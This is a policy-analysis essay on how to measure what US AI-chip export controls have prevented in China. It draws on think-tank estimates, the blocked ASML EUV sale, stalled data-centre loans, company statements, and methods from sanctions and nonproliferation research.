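The evidence supports parts of each account. China set targets for replacing foreign chip equipment in 2015, three years before the recent round of American controls. But according to CSIS, the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people working to remove American suppliers in 2019 because it feared US controls, though no significant ones applied to it yet. In October 2025, IFP also suggested that Beijing might be refusing weaker chips to bargain for better ones. IFP expected the Chinese restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink because domestic factories could not meet demand. Beijing has since admitted small batches, but the stock in Hong Kong suggests that it will tolerate a shortage for longer than IFP expected. Mainland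 sellers were asking about three times as much for H200 servers as a year earlier, so buyers were not staying away by choice.

The H800 and H20 sales before April 2025 are the best evidence of what Chinese companies would buy if allowed to, but they do not show what Beijing would now let them buy.

### What the studies of looser rules imply

Two think tanks have estimated how much compute China would gain if the US allowed it to buy better chips. Their results are also estimates of how much compute the restrictions keep China from gaining.

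IFP studied the B30A, a chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China and that has half the performance of its B300. The study assumes that in 2026 American companies make 26.1 million H100e, Chinese companies make about 630,000, and the United States gets three-quarters of the American chips that do not go to China. It then compares the compute each country gains during the year.

| Chips that reach China in 2026 | US advantage if supply can expand | US advantage if it cannot |
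|---|---|---|
| None | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4% of US chips, all smuggled | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

In the most extreme of the nine scenarios, 45% of American AI chip revenue comes from China, supply is fixed, and China ends the year 1.1 times ahead.

The Trump administration did not approve Blackwell sales, so the smuggling row is the closest to what happened. In that row, China gets about 1 million H100e from American chips. If China had received 26% of Nvidia's output, that would have been about 4.3 million H100e, and 45% would have been about 7.4 million. By this estimate, refusing to allow B30A sales kept between 3 million and 6 million H100e out of China in one year.

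Those figures depend on Beijing letting the chips in, which is doubtful given its treatment of the H200. The study also leaves out rented chips, and its forecast of Chinese production may be too low. If domestic supply reaches the 3.5 million chips that Tom's Hardware reported as possible for 2026, and they average half the performance of an H100, Chinese production would be nearly three times what IFP assumed. The 31-fold advantage would then fall to about 11-fold, even without counting smuggled chips.

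The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank that favours strict controls, did a similar exercise for the H200. Its *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow exports of about 890,000 chips, enough to raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. With 280,000 of them, DeepSeek would match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March.

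If a shipment of 890,000 H100e is more than 250% of the baseline, the baseline is at most about 360,000 H100e. That looks more like one year of Chinese chip production than everything Chinese companies can use. Measured against ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, the same shipment would be an increase of 32%. Both percentages can be correct, but reading the larger one as a change in China's total stock would overstate the restriction's effect about eightfold.

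The H200 decision also tested the forecast. At $27,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in the quarter to October 2026 would buy about 89,000 H200s, a tenth of the number in the IAPS scenario. IAPS had calculated what the US rule would allow, and China took far less. Such a study estimates the most a restriction could prevent, but the actual effect may be much smaller.

### Does a chip denied to China go to an American buyer?

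The subtraction at the start used a fixed world total of 20 million H100e. That is right if factories are already making as many chips as they can, because every chip China gains is then one somebody else loses, but wrong if Chinese money would have led factories to make more.

If everyone else would have kept their 17.2 million H100e whatever China bought, China would have needed about 7.4 million to hold 30% of the resulting total of 24.6 million. The estimate of averted compute would then rise from 3.2 million to 4.6 million H100e. At a 15% share, it would stay at about 0.2 million.

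AI chip supply looks close to fixed in the short run. The Institute for Progress reports that orders for TSMC's most advanced chipmaking capacity were three times what it could supply, and that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026. The best evidence came in early March 2026, when Nvidia paused H200 production to wait for Beijing's approval and reportedly switched the capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers.

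Making H200s for China could delay more computing power for American customers than it gives China. Each H200 uses six stacks of memory and each B200 uses eight of the same kind, so producing 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s. A B200 does 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200, so China would gain 100,000 H100e while American customers would wait for about 170,000. In this case, a ban does more for the American lead than you would estimate by counting only China's chips.

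For chips that already exist, the same institute finds only weak public evidence of a trade-off. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025, and combined sales of the H100 and H200 outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, the price of renting an H200 rose by about a quarter during 2025, so some American companies might have bought the chips at the price offered to China.

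The H20 ban also shows that chips do not always find another buyer. IFP argued in April 2025 that several firms were willing to buy each chip Nvidia produced and that halting the H20 orders would free capacity for others. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted H20 stock and purchase commitments. It later sold some of the stock outside China, which added only $180 million to its results. Finished chips designed for one market are hard to sell elsewhere, even though factories can switch to other products.

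Chinese companies may also still be able to use a chip that the controls keep out of China. An American cloud company may buy the chip, install it in Malaysia and rent it to ByteDance. In that case, the ban changes the chip's owner and location but hardly changes how much compute China has.

Scarcity also limits the share of the world's AI compute that China could plausibly have had without the controls. About 75% of that compute is in the United States. If supply had been fixed, a 30% share inside China would have required the American share to fall to 70% or less, even if no other country had any chips. Chinese companies would have had to outbid Microsoft, Google and Meta for chips. Over four years, though, TSMC and the memory makers could have built more factories if they had expected Chinese orders, so the long-run answer probably lies between fixed supply and supply that expands to meet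 all Chinese demand.

### The machine that SMIC never received

One averted purchase is unusually well documented. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes what followed. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could claim jurisdiction if American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, but an audit found that the parts did not. The officials then lobbied the Dutch government through at least four rounds of talks, and on 18 July 2019 they gave the Dutch prime minister an intelligence report at the White House. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government decided not to renew it.

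The record includes most of the details an evaluator would want, including the seller, the $150 million price, the licence, and the government's change of mind under pressure. ASML has never named the customer, but Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. According to *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, ASML said in June 2026 that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China. It is less clear why ASML did not deliver the machine while the licence was valid. The case belongs in a "no controls" comparison only if that comparison removes American diplomacy as well as American rules.

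Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, builds a much larger claim on this purchase in his AI Frontiers essay. Starting from that one machine, he makes four inferences:

1. SMIC "would probably" have bought many more machines.
2. China's government would likely have increased its investment in the company.
3. SMIC would likely have become a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC.
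4. Western companies would likely have invested less, expecting SMIC to push down profits.

Each step is reasonable, but the uncertainty accumulates. If, for example, each of the first three inferences has a 70% chance of being right if the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Later in the essay, Miller drops the qualifications and calls SMIC a "close second" to TSMC in the counterfactual scenario.

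His third inference is the most doubtful. Samsung and Intel could buy EUV machines, yet TSMC still has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity. The machines seem necessary for making such chips cheaply, but owning them has not been enough to catch TSMC. To do that, SMIC would have had to use them better than two richer and more experienced companies did.

Miller's first inference depends on what else would have changed. If Washington had lost only the argument over one machine, it would presumably have kept lobbying the Dutch. In December 2020 it also put SMIC on a trade blacklist that covered American EUV technology. SMIC would have had little time to place more orders. Miller's scenario assumes none of the later restrictions happened, so it measures the effect of the whole campaign.

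SMIC's production without an EUV machine also helps show how much the blocked sale mattered. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes Gregory Allen's finding that SMIC was selling chips of the 7-nanometre generation by July 2022 at the latest. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that SMIC and Huawei did this by adapting older lithography tools that they could still import. The output is small, and IFP cites estimates that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips are usable, against a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. The loss from the blocked sale is therefore what SMIC would have made with EUV minus what it makes without it.

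An evaluator can record one machine as averted with high confidence. ASML's records could help test Miller's first inference, since SMIC may have ordered or discussed more machines before the licence lapsed. His other inferences concern decisions that nobody ever had to make, so those decisions won't appear in any order book.

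## Tracking projects that were planned and then dropped

SMIC's failed attempt to buy an EUV machine is unusually well documented because ASML needed a government licence to sell it. Most dropped projects leave fewer records. But a company that wants to build a data centre has to reserve land and power, order chips and usually borrow money, and the other parties to those deals keep their records even if the company drops the project.

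The weeks after 16 November 2026, when BIS announced its rule on rented computing power, are the best chance so far to collect such records while they are fresh. Banks were then arranging several loans for data centres with Chinese customers, and Tencent and Alibaba reported quarterly results two and three days after the announcement.

### The loans that stalled

Many of the borrowers are neoclouds, companies that buy Nvidia chips, rent out the computing power and repay their loans from the rent. If BIS refuses a licence, a neocloud may end up with a building but no chips, or with chips but no tenant, and its lenders share the loss.

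Bloomberg reported on four of the loans below in late November, in coverage carried by NDTV. *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, an early-December Reuters report published by The Business Times, covers the fifth, Zankore's.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres (Malaysia) | $6.6 billion | ByteDance, among others | Some lenders are delaying while they investigate further |
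| Zankore (Indonesia) | Up to $3.1 billion, signed in September | None named | Efforts to bring in more lenders have stalled, and Zankore has drawn no money |
| Aolani (site in Malaysia) | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks are reassessing |
| Digital Halo (site in Malaysia) | $372 million | Alibaba, among others | One bank has declined, and others are asking more questions |
| GMI Cloud (site in Thailand) | $300 million | Tencent | At least one fund has declined |

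None of these reports describes a cancelled loan. Bridge accounts for 85% of the $7.75 billion sought by borrowers other than Zankore, so whether the rule looks costly will depend on whether Bridge gets its loan.

"Paused" also covers very different situations. Digital Halo's loan is fully underwritten, so the arranging banks have promised the whole sum whether or not others join. If other banks decline, the arrangers carry more risk, but the borrower may still get its money. Aolani has no such assurance. According to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, bankers at five lenders had discussed pulling out or not joining, and some called the loan dead. Aolani said it was working with regulators and lenders so that the project could go ahead.

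Some of the caution began before the rule. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, reported on 18 November that Citi and JPMorgan had added terms on US chip exports to a Bridge loan. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* traces the tighter wording to February, when Bridge removed Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, from its sites. The November date alone would wrongly suggest that the new rule prompted the wording. GMI Cloud's proposed terms would require it to repay everything early if Tencent were added to a US list of restricted parties. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* says lenders had been asking for such protections for a couple of months.

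Investors were also getting nervous about AI in general. DayOne, a data centre company whose biggest customer is ByteDance, put a US share listing worth up to $5 billion on hold in November. The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans* attributes the pause mainly to doubts about high valuations, so the rule probably wasn't the main cause. The Nasdaq 100 had fallen more than 6% that month. Firmus Grid had abandoned its Australian listing in October, before the rule existed, and AirTrunk had postponed a listing in Singapore until 2027.

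Total lending figures are too early to show the rule's effect. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, according to the Reuters report. The rule had existed for only about two weeks of that period, so even a complete halt in lending would barely change the total.

Ben Kostrzewa, a trade lawyer quoted by Bloomberg, expects the rule to slow data centre construction without stopping it. Analysts at S&P, the credit rating company, think lenders would remain more cautious even if Washington reversed the rule tomorrow. If the analysts are right, an evaluator can't assume that the rule's effect ends when the rule does.

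### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the company would now take longer to train the next version of Hunyuan, its language model. He said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, saw no effect on the cloud business, because it mostly runs finished models, which needs only a fairly small number of Chinese chips.

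A year earlier Tencent had described the opposite problem. In 2025 it said that chip shortages were holding back cloud growth, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, and in August of that year it said it had enough chips to train models for years, according to ServerNews' *Tencent* (2026). Both changes may be real, since Chinese chips have improved and newer models need more compute. But Tencent also had reasons to make its newer claims whether or not they were true. Its shares had fallen the day before the call, so it wanted to reassure investors about revenue, and a late model is easier to explain if Washington caused the delay.

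In September, Alibaba announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. On 19 November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower both that target and its capital spending, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reports. He expected cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% in the next financial year, compared with 53% in the latest quarter. If growth would otherwise have stayed at 53%, this slowdown would reduce revenue by roughly $3 billion to $8 billion a year at the business's present size.

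Alibaba also had other reasons to spend less. Its shares were down about 40% for the year, and in the latest quarter it spent 34.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) more cash than it took in. It might have trimmed a very ambitious target anyway.

Wu also said that the chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, could already train very large models. T-Head had filed for a Hong Kong share listing earlier that month, so he had a strong reason to praise them. His remark that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest years for computing power in China deserves more weight, since it doesn't help sell Alibaba's cloud services. It is also specific enough to check. If cloud revenue grows by 50% between April 2027 and March 2028, the warning was too gloomy.

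The delays to Chinese models are harder to check, because the accounts of these calls give no dates for the next Hunyuan model or Alibaba's next Qwen model. Wu said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Qwen. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told The Straits Times that he expects new models to come out much more slowly. He also said that buyers such as DeepSeek already wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

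An evaluator could record the past intervals between releases now, then check whether later intervals are longer. The first new releases will provide little evidence. For example, Qwen 4 was already in training in September, so even if it appears on time, the rule may still delay its successor.

### Fixing the list of projects

News reports about stalled loans are a biased sample, because a loan that closes on schedule rarely makes the news. The remedy is to list the projects first and find out what happened to them later. The procedure has six steps:

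1. **Choose a date before companies could react.** The day before the announcement is too late, for reasons explained below.
2. **Define a project as computing power planned for a Chinese customer.** A building is the wrong unit. DayOne is ending an 18-megawatt lease with a Megaspeed subsidiary, but the building will still be there and an American tenant may take the space.
3. **Collect every project that meets the definition.** Useful sources include loan documents, land and power contracts, chip orders, licence applications and company announcements. For each project, record its size in H100e, country, customer, chips, planned opening date and how far it had got.
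4. **Fix the list.** Publish it or leave it with a third party. Projects that turn up later go on a separate list, since people often hear of a project only because it collapsed.
5. **Check each project after 6 and 12 months.** Record whether it is going ahead (and whether it has a licence), still waiting, cancelled, moved to another country or switched to Chinese chips.
6. **Compare the cancellations with those among similar projects** that the rule does not affect.

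For this rule, the checks would be in May and November 2027. Existing operators have until 17 February to obtain a licence, so by May most should know whether they have one.

The date chosen in the first step has a large effect on the list, as Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent shows. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) reports that the press revealed the contract on 30 September and its cancellation on 4 November. A list starting on 15 November would omit this contract, which was worth about $7 billion, with roughly 30% payable at the start. In early November Nvidia also told its cloud customers to sell at least 51% of their capacity to non-Chinese companies, so some operators may have dropped plans before BIS announced anything.

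A list dated 30 September includes the Oracle lease but misses later plans. For example, Aolani signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts in Malaysia on 19 October, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). The simplest solution is to keep a main list for 30 September and a supplement for plans announced between then and 15 November, and to report the results for each.

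In September, Aolani (2026) also announced 22,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, about 75,000 H100e, for sites in Malaysia and the Philippines. The $480 million loan may pay for some of those chips, and the 500 megawatts may include space for later ones, so an evaluator who lists all three separately could count part of the plan more than once. Letters of intent commit a company to much less than a signed loan or a chip order, so the list should record how firm each plan was, and the results should report firm and loose plans separately.

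### A worked example

Suppose the list contains 100 units of planned computing power, each of 1,000 H100e. A year later the evaluator finds:

| Outcome after a year | Units |
|---|---|
| Going ahead as planned | 60 |
| Cancelled | 20 |
| Moved to another country | 10 |
| Switched to Chinese chips | 10 |

A count of projects that did not go ahead as planned gives 40, and an official defending the rule might say that it stopped 40% of them. But 20 of those units still exist in another form, which leaves 20 cancelled. Data centres also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a lost customer or a shortage of power. If a tenth of such projects fail in any year, 10 of the 100 would have failed without the rule, so the rule accounts for about 10 cancellations:

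cancellations due to the rule = 20 − (10% × 100) = 10

The ordinary failure rate matters as much as anything on the list. If it is 5%, the rule accounts for 15 cancellations, and if it is 20%, the rule accounts for none. The usual way to estimate the rate is to watch a control group, in this case similar projects without Chinese customers. If 5 of 50 fail, the best estimate is 10%, but with so few projects the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. The rule could then account for as many as 16 cancellations or none.

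A good control group is also hard to find. Projects in Malaysia are unsuitable because the rule requires a licence for chips going there even if no customer is Chinese. Data centres in India or Australia are better, but the rule may help them by freeing chips and bank loans that Chinese customers would have used. That would lower their failure rate and make the rule look more effective than it was. A failure rate from 2024 or 2025 would avoid this problem, though lenders were much keener on data centres then than in November 2026.

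### Where displaced projects go

Counting only the 10 cancellations leaves out what happens to the 20 displaced units. Moving a project delays it. If the 10 units that move abroad open six months late, Chinese companies lose the equivalent of five units for a year.

Several projects could move easily. Aolani's September plan already included the Philippines, which is not among the countries where every advanced chip now needs a licence. PaleBlueDot, a California neocloud, plans sites in South Korea and Japan for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Neither country is on that list, but lenders are asking whether the projects need licences anyway, because the rule's limit on serving Chinese customers applies almost everywhere. Moving a project therefore helps only if the new site stays below the threshold or gets a licence.

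Not every blocked customer needs to move. Infobae reported that large contracts between American cloud companies and ByteDance and Alibaba remained in force after Oracle cancelled the Tencent lease. Another Chinese company may also take over the chips from a cancelled lease, in which case China as a whole loses no computing power.

Alibaba says it is switching to Chinese chips. HK01 reports that the next Qwen model is already training on T-Head chips and that Wu expects most of the training in 2027 and 2028 to run on them. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business magazine, adds that T-Head should supply most of Alibaba's new AI compute after 2027. The training began before the rule, so the rule cannot have caused it, although earlier controls may have. An evaluator would need the September list to know which projects planned to use Chinese chips from the start.

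A switch can also hurt a company that isn't on the list. According to Ho, SMIC is running at 98% of its capacity. If it cannot make more chips, then when Alibaba uses Chinese chips for a project it had planned to run on Nvidia hardware, fewer are left for DeepSeek and smaller companies. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from their rivals.

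In the example, the 10 units that switched may therefore have displaced up to 10 units of other companies' projects. The loss to China would be 10 units if factories can expand and up to 20 if they can't, not counting the delays. Chinese chips are also slower, so the switched projects will appear to have lost nothing if the evaluator counts chips instead of measuring in H100e.

### What licence records add

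The licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November cover requests to sell 3,444,160 Nvidia H200s and AMD MI325Xs to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of those chips across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

Very few of the approved chips had arrived by the summer. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites reports that buyers had received none by May, and a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia's later sales of $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, after which it stopped shipping them. That gives a rough breakdown of the requests:

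| Chips requested | Number | Share | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | About 89,000 | 3% | Nothing |
| Approved but not delivered | About 791,000 | 23% | Mainly Beijing's limits and Nvidia's decision to stop |
| No approval in the records | About 2,564,000 | 74% | A mixture of refusals, returned or undecided applications and inflated requests |

The first row is uncertain because Nvidia's figure covers other chips of the same generation and excludes AMD's chips. It is also hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $16 billion at $27,000 each. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales. The Hong Kong chips should not count as delivered for most purposes, since nobody is using them.

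The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives no number for refusals, so the last row is not a count of averted purchases. The row may also include the 1.12 million H200s in the ByteDance and Alibaba applications that BIS returned, which would make up 44% of it.

Some requests were probably never realistic. On 19 December 2025 Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent. At $27,000 each, they would have cost about $12 billion, or 80 billion yuan. Tencent's total capital spending in 2025 was about 79 billion yuan, though by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending more than that in three months. Nvidia may have been asking for several years' supply, or for far more than it expected BIS to allow. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, but only about 75,000 were H200s. It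 would be wrong to count the remaining 370,000 or so H200s Nvidia requested as a dropped project without evidence that Tencent had a site and the money for them.

Refusal counts miss applications that nobody files. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licences for the H200, so sellers had little reason to apply. Once the policy changed, they applied to export 3.4 million chips in about six months. Some of that demand must have existed before anyone applied to meet it. Few refusals under a strict rule can therefore mean that the rule is deterring nearly everyone from applying.

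The November rule lets investigators estimate the missing applications directly, because the list of projects can show who ought to apply. Suppose the list names 60 operators that serve Chinese customers above the threshold, and 35 have applied by 17 February 2027. The other 25 have dropped those customers, shrunk below the threshold or carried on without a licence. Investigators could then look at 25 named companies instead of guessing how many potential applicants gave up. This would require BIS to share the applicants' names, or Congress to publish them as it did in November.

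A project may also have been dropped even though its licence was approved. Lenders may now refuse to release money until a borrower has its licence, according to Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith. People involved in such deals told Reuters that lenders may cancel an unused loan if the licence never comes. If a licence were approved after the lender had cancelled the loan, the records would still show a success for the applicant.

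### Projects that never reach the list

Even a careful list of dropped projects over-represents companies that borrow. A neocloud has to describe its project to a dozen banks, and some of the bankers talk to reporters. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 and can pay for many of them without telling a lender. If rich companies are better at getting round the rule, a list built from loans will make the rule look more effective than it is.

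The list also omits projects that a company would have proposed in 2027 without the rule. The evaluator can estimate some of these losses by counting new plans. If Chinese companies signed 20 leases abroad each quarter before the rule and five afterwards, 15 a quarter have probably been lost, even if every project on the original list survives. Secrecy could explain part of such a fall, because a company that expects BIS to ask about its customers has good reason to stop announcing them.

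It is also hard to estimate how many new projects would have been planned without the controls. Loans to data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region went from almost nothing to more than $49 billion in about three years, according to Bloomberg. Assuming that this growth would have continued leads to a very high estimate of missing projects in 2027, but the estimate may be close to zero if the market is assumed to have been overheated already.

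## Learning from studies of sanctions, nuclear programmes and earlier export controls

Long before the first AI chip rule, researchers were trying to count events that never happened, such as trade sanctions that governments threatened but didn't need to impose, and nuclear weapons that countries considered building but decided against. Economists have also studied export controls that the United States applied to Chinese companies before 2022, and some of these studies used a proper control group.

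### Threats that never become sanctions

For decades, research on economic sanctions was pessimistic about whether they work. The standard data set, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, rates 34% of the sanctions between 1900 and 1990 as successes. Robert Pape rechecked their cases and counted only 5% as successes. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that such counts miss most of the successes, because a government that would give in to sanctions has good reason to do so before they start.

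Suppose Washington demands that two countries each change a law, and threatens sanctions that would cost each of them $10 billion. Keeping the law is worth $5 billion to one country and $50 billion to the other. If both believe the threat, the first changes its law at once. The second refuses, and keeps refusing after Washington imposes the sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions would include only the second case, a failure.

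To test the idea, Drezner needed cases in which a country threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and the standard data set had only five among its 116 cases. Threats over security are often secret, so he used disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where American officials announce their threats through a formal procedure. He counted a case as a success only if the other country changed its conduct and not just its promises.

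| Dispute | Success when the threat was enough or the US let it drop | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

Chance could produce a gap as large as the one for trade barriers about one time in ten, but it is much less likely to produce the other two.

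Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, seem to find the opposite, that sanctions work more often once imposed than when only threatened. They used a larger data set that includes security disputes and runs from 1945 to 2005. Of 625 threats, 134 (21%) worked before any sanctions began, while 93 of the 285 sanctions that followed (33%) worked.

The two studies divide by different things, however. Drezner's 67% leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions, which flatters threats, because those failures move into the other column. Morgan and Kobayashi count them as failed threats. Both calculations are possible with either data set:

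| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|
| Success among threats that did not lead to sanctions | 67% | 39% |
| Success before sanctions, among all threats | 46% | 21% |
| Success of imposed sanctions | 42% | 33% |
| Share of all successes that came before sanctions | 78% | 59% |

The first three rows don't settle whether threats work better than sanctions. The last row supports Drezner's more important claim, because in both data sets most of the successes came before any sanctions were imposed. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would have missed them.

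These percentages shouldn't be applied to AI chips. Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat or act tied to a specific demand, and the data set that Morgan and Kobayashi used leaves out restrictions that come without one. The US government mostly attaches no such demand to the chip controls. It wants to prevent certain data centres from being built, whether or not China's government concedes anything. The importance of anticipation does carry over, since companies may drop plans or rush to buy chips before BIS acts.

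Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments bargain as the theory predicts. In theory, for example, threats work better when the issue matters more to the country making them, but in their data such threats worked less often. They suggest studying how officials enforce the law and how companies adjust to it, which also describes what happens with chips better than bargaining between governments does.

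### Correcting for who gets into the data

Drezner searched for the missing cases. The alternative is to model how cases go missing, usually starting with a method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979.

Heckman's method has one equation for whether a case gets into the data and another for how it turns out. Take the example of AI data centres again. A company's cash and experience help to predict whether it will start a project. So does something nobody has measured, such as a determined founder, who may also get a better data centre built. Companies that start against the odds will then tend to have unusually determined founders, and their data centres will look better than cash and experience would lead one to expect:

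average score of projects that start = score predicted from measured traits + ρ × σ × λ

The term ρ (rho) is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between the unmeasured influences on starting and those on the score. The spread σ (sigma) is how much scores vary among companies with the same measured traits. The last term, λ (lambda), grows as starting becomes less likely. If the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve, λ is the height of the curve at the cut-off between starting and not starting, divided by the share of companies that start.

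Suppose ρ is 0.5 and σ is 20 points, so that ρ × σ is 10.

| Chance of starting | λ | Added to the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 2 points |
| 50% | 0.80 | 8 points |
| 10% | 1.75 | 17.5 points |

If export controls cut the chance of starting from 90% to 50% and did nothing else, the average score of the surviving projects would rise by 6 points.

To correct for this, the evaluator first uses all the possible projects, including those that never started, to estimate each one's chance of starting, and calculates each project's λ from that estimate. The evaluator then compares the scores of the projects that did start, including λ as an extra explanatory variable to separate the effect of selection from the other effects.

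This method works well only if something affects whether a project starts but has no direct effect on its score. Suppose BIS assigned licence applications to its officers by lottery, and some officers were stricter than others. Companies with lenient officers start 90% of their projects, and companies with strict officers start 50%. The projects that start average 72 points in the lenient group and 78 in the strict group. Because the companies are otherwise identical, the 6-point gap must come from selection, and the evaluator can calculate from it that ρ × σ = 10.

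Without such a factor, λ depends only on traits already in the score equation. Poor companies might build worse data centres because they lack money, while the few that manage to start might be unusually determined. The data alone could not separate the two effects, so the answer would rest on assuming that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. The lottery would also fail if strict officers attached conditions that made data centres smaller, since the officer would then affect the score directly.

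Nooruddin applied this approach to sanctions, using a version for outcomes that are either success or failure. His data pair the United States with other countries in each year after 1945, giving 3,783 pairs on whether the United States imposed sanctions and 204 on whether they worked. He estimated ρ at −0.85. Unmeasured traits that attract sanctions, such as a defiant government, also seem to make them fail, so the raw success rate understates how often sanctions would work on an average country. The correction also cut the estimated influence of the sanctions' cost to the target by about half.

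The model depends on three factors that Nooruddin used to predict whether the United States would impose sanctions, but not whether the sanctions would succeed: being in the Western Hemisphere, being a major power and belonging to the Soviet bloc. None is a convincing choice. Nooruddin argues that nearby countries are more vulnerable to American sanctions, which would affect whether the sanctions succeed. Morgan and Kobayashi, in a similar model, assume that a military dispute affects whether a country makes a threat but not whether the threat succeeds. But Nooruddin found that such disputes made imposed sanctions much less likely to succeed.

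Drezner also objects that the model has no stage at which a country can give in to a threat, and that it counts success only in the last year of a sanction. A 30-year embargo, like the one on Cuba, therefore adds about 30 yearly failures and can have a large effect on the results.

### Nuclear programmes that countries never started

The closest parallel to an averted data centre is probably a nuclear weapons programme that a government decided not to begin. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied such cases using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

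Congress passed laws in the 1970s that made American threats to sanction countries seeking the bomb much more believable. Miller argues that governments that depended on the United States would then consider the likely punishment before starting a programme, so only governments with little to lose would go ahead, and sanctions would usually fail against them.

Miller's measure of dependence covers economic and military ties, including trade, aid and American troops. If his theory is right, dependent countries should have become less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat of sanctions was credible, compared with countries that depended less on the United States. Miller found that pattern. Unlike many claims of hidden success, this one could have failed, because several close American allies starting nuclear programmes in the 1980s would have counted against it.

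Sanctions on programmes already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases (14%), by Miller's count in his 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*. The failures include Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002. South Korea and Taiwan did give up their programmes, but both had started before the new laws and had not expected such a strong response. Sanctions can also work when they do more damage than a government expected, which Miller thinks helps explain why Iraq backed down.

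*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) reviews Miller's book and includes his reply. The reviewers broadly accept that the threat of sanctions deterred some programmes, but they raise several problems that would also affect a study of chip controls.

**Other things changed at about the same time.** The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales in the mid-1970s. Matthew Fuhrmann thinks Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may pick up some effects of the treaty. Miller replies that dependence on the United States still matters when he accounts for which countries had ratified the treaty. Four countries also began programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone had not been enough to prevent new ones. He also doubts that the exporters' group could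 explain why countries firmly aligned with the United States no longer started programmes while others still did.

**Researchers have little evidence of what governments were thinking.** Julia Macdonald points out that Miller often infers whether a threat was believable from whether the country complied. A government can believe a threat and defy it anyway, or comply for other reasons. Miller agrees that more internal documents would have helped, and says secrecy and language barriers limited what he could use.

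**The United States made exceptions.** Jayita Sarkar notes that Washington tolerated Pakistan's programme when it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and allowed nuclear fuel shipments to India. She doubts such an inconsistent policy could have had much effect. Miller replies that the policy was still far stricter than before 1964, when Washington rarely threatened anyone and considered helping France get the bomb.

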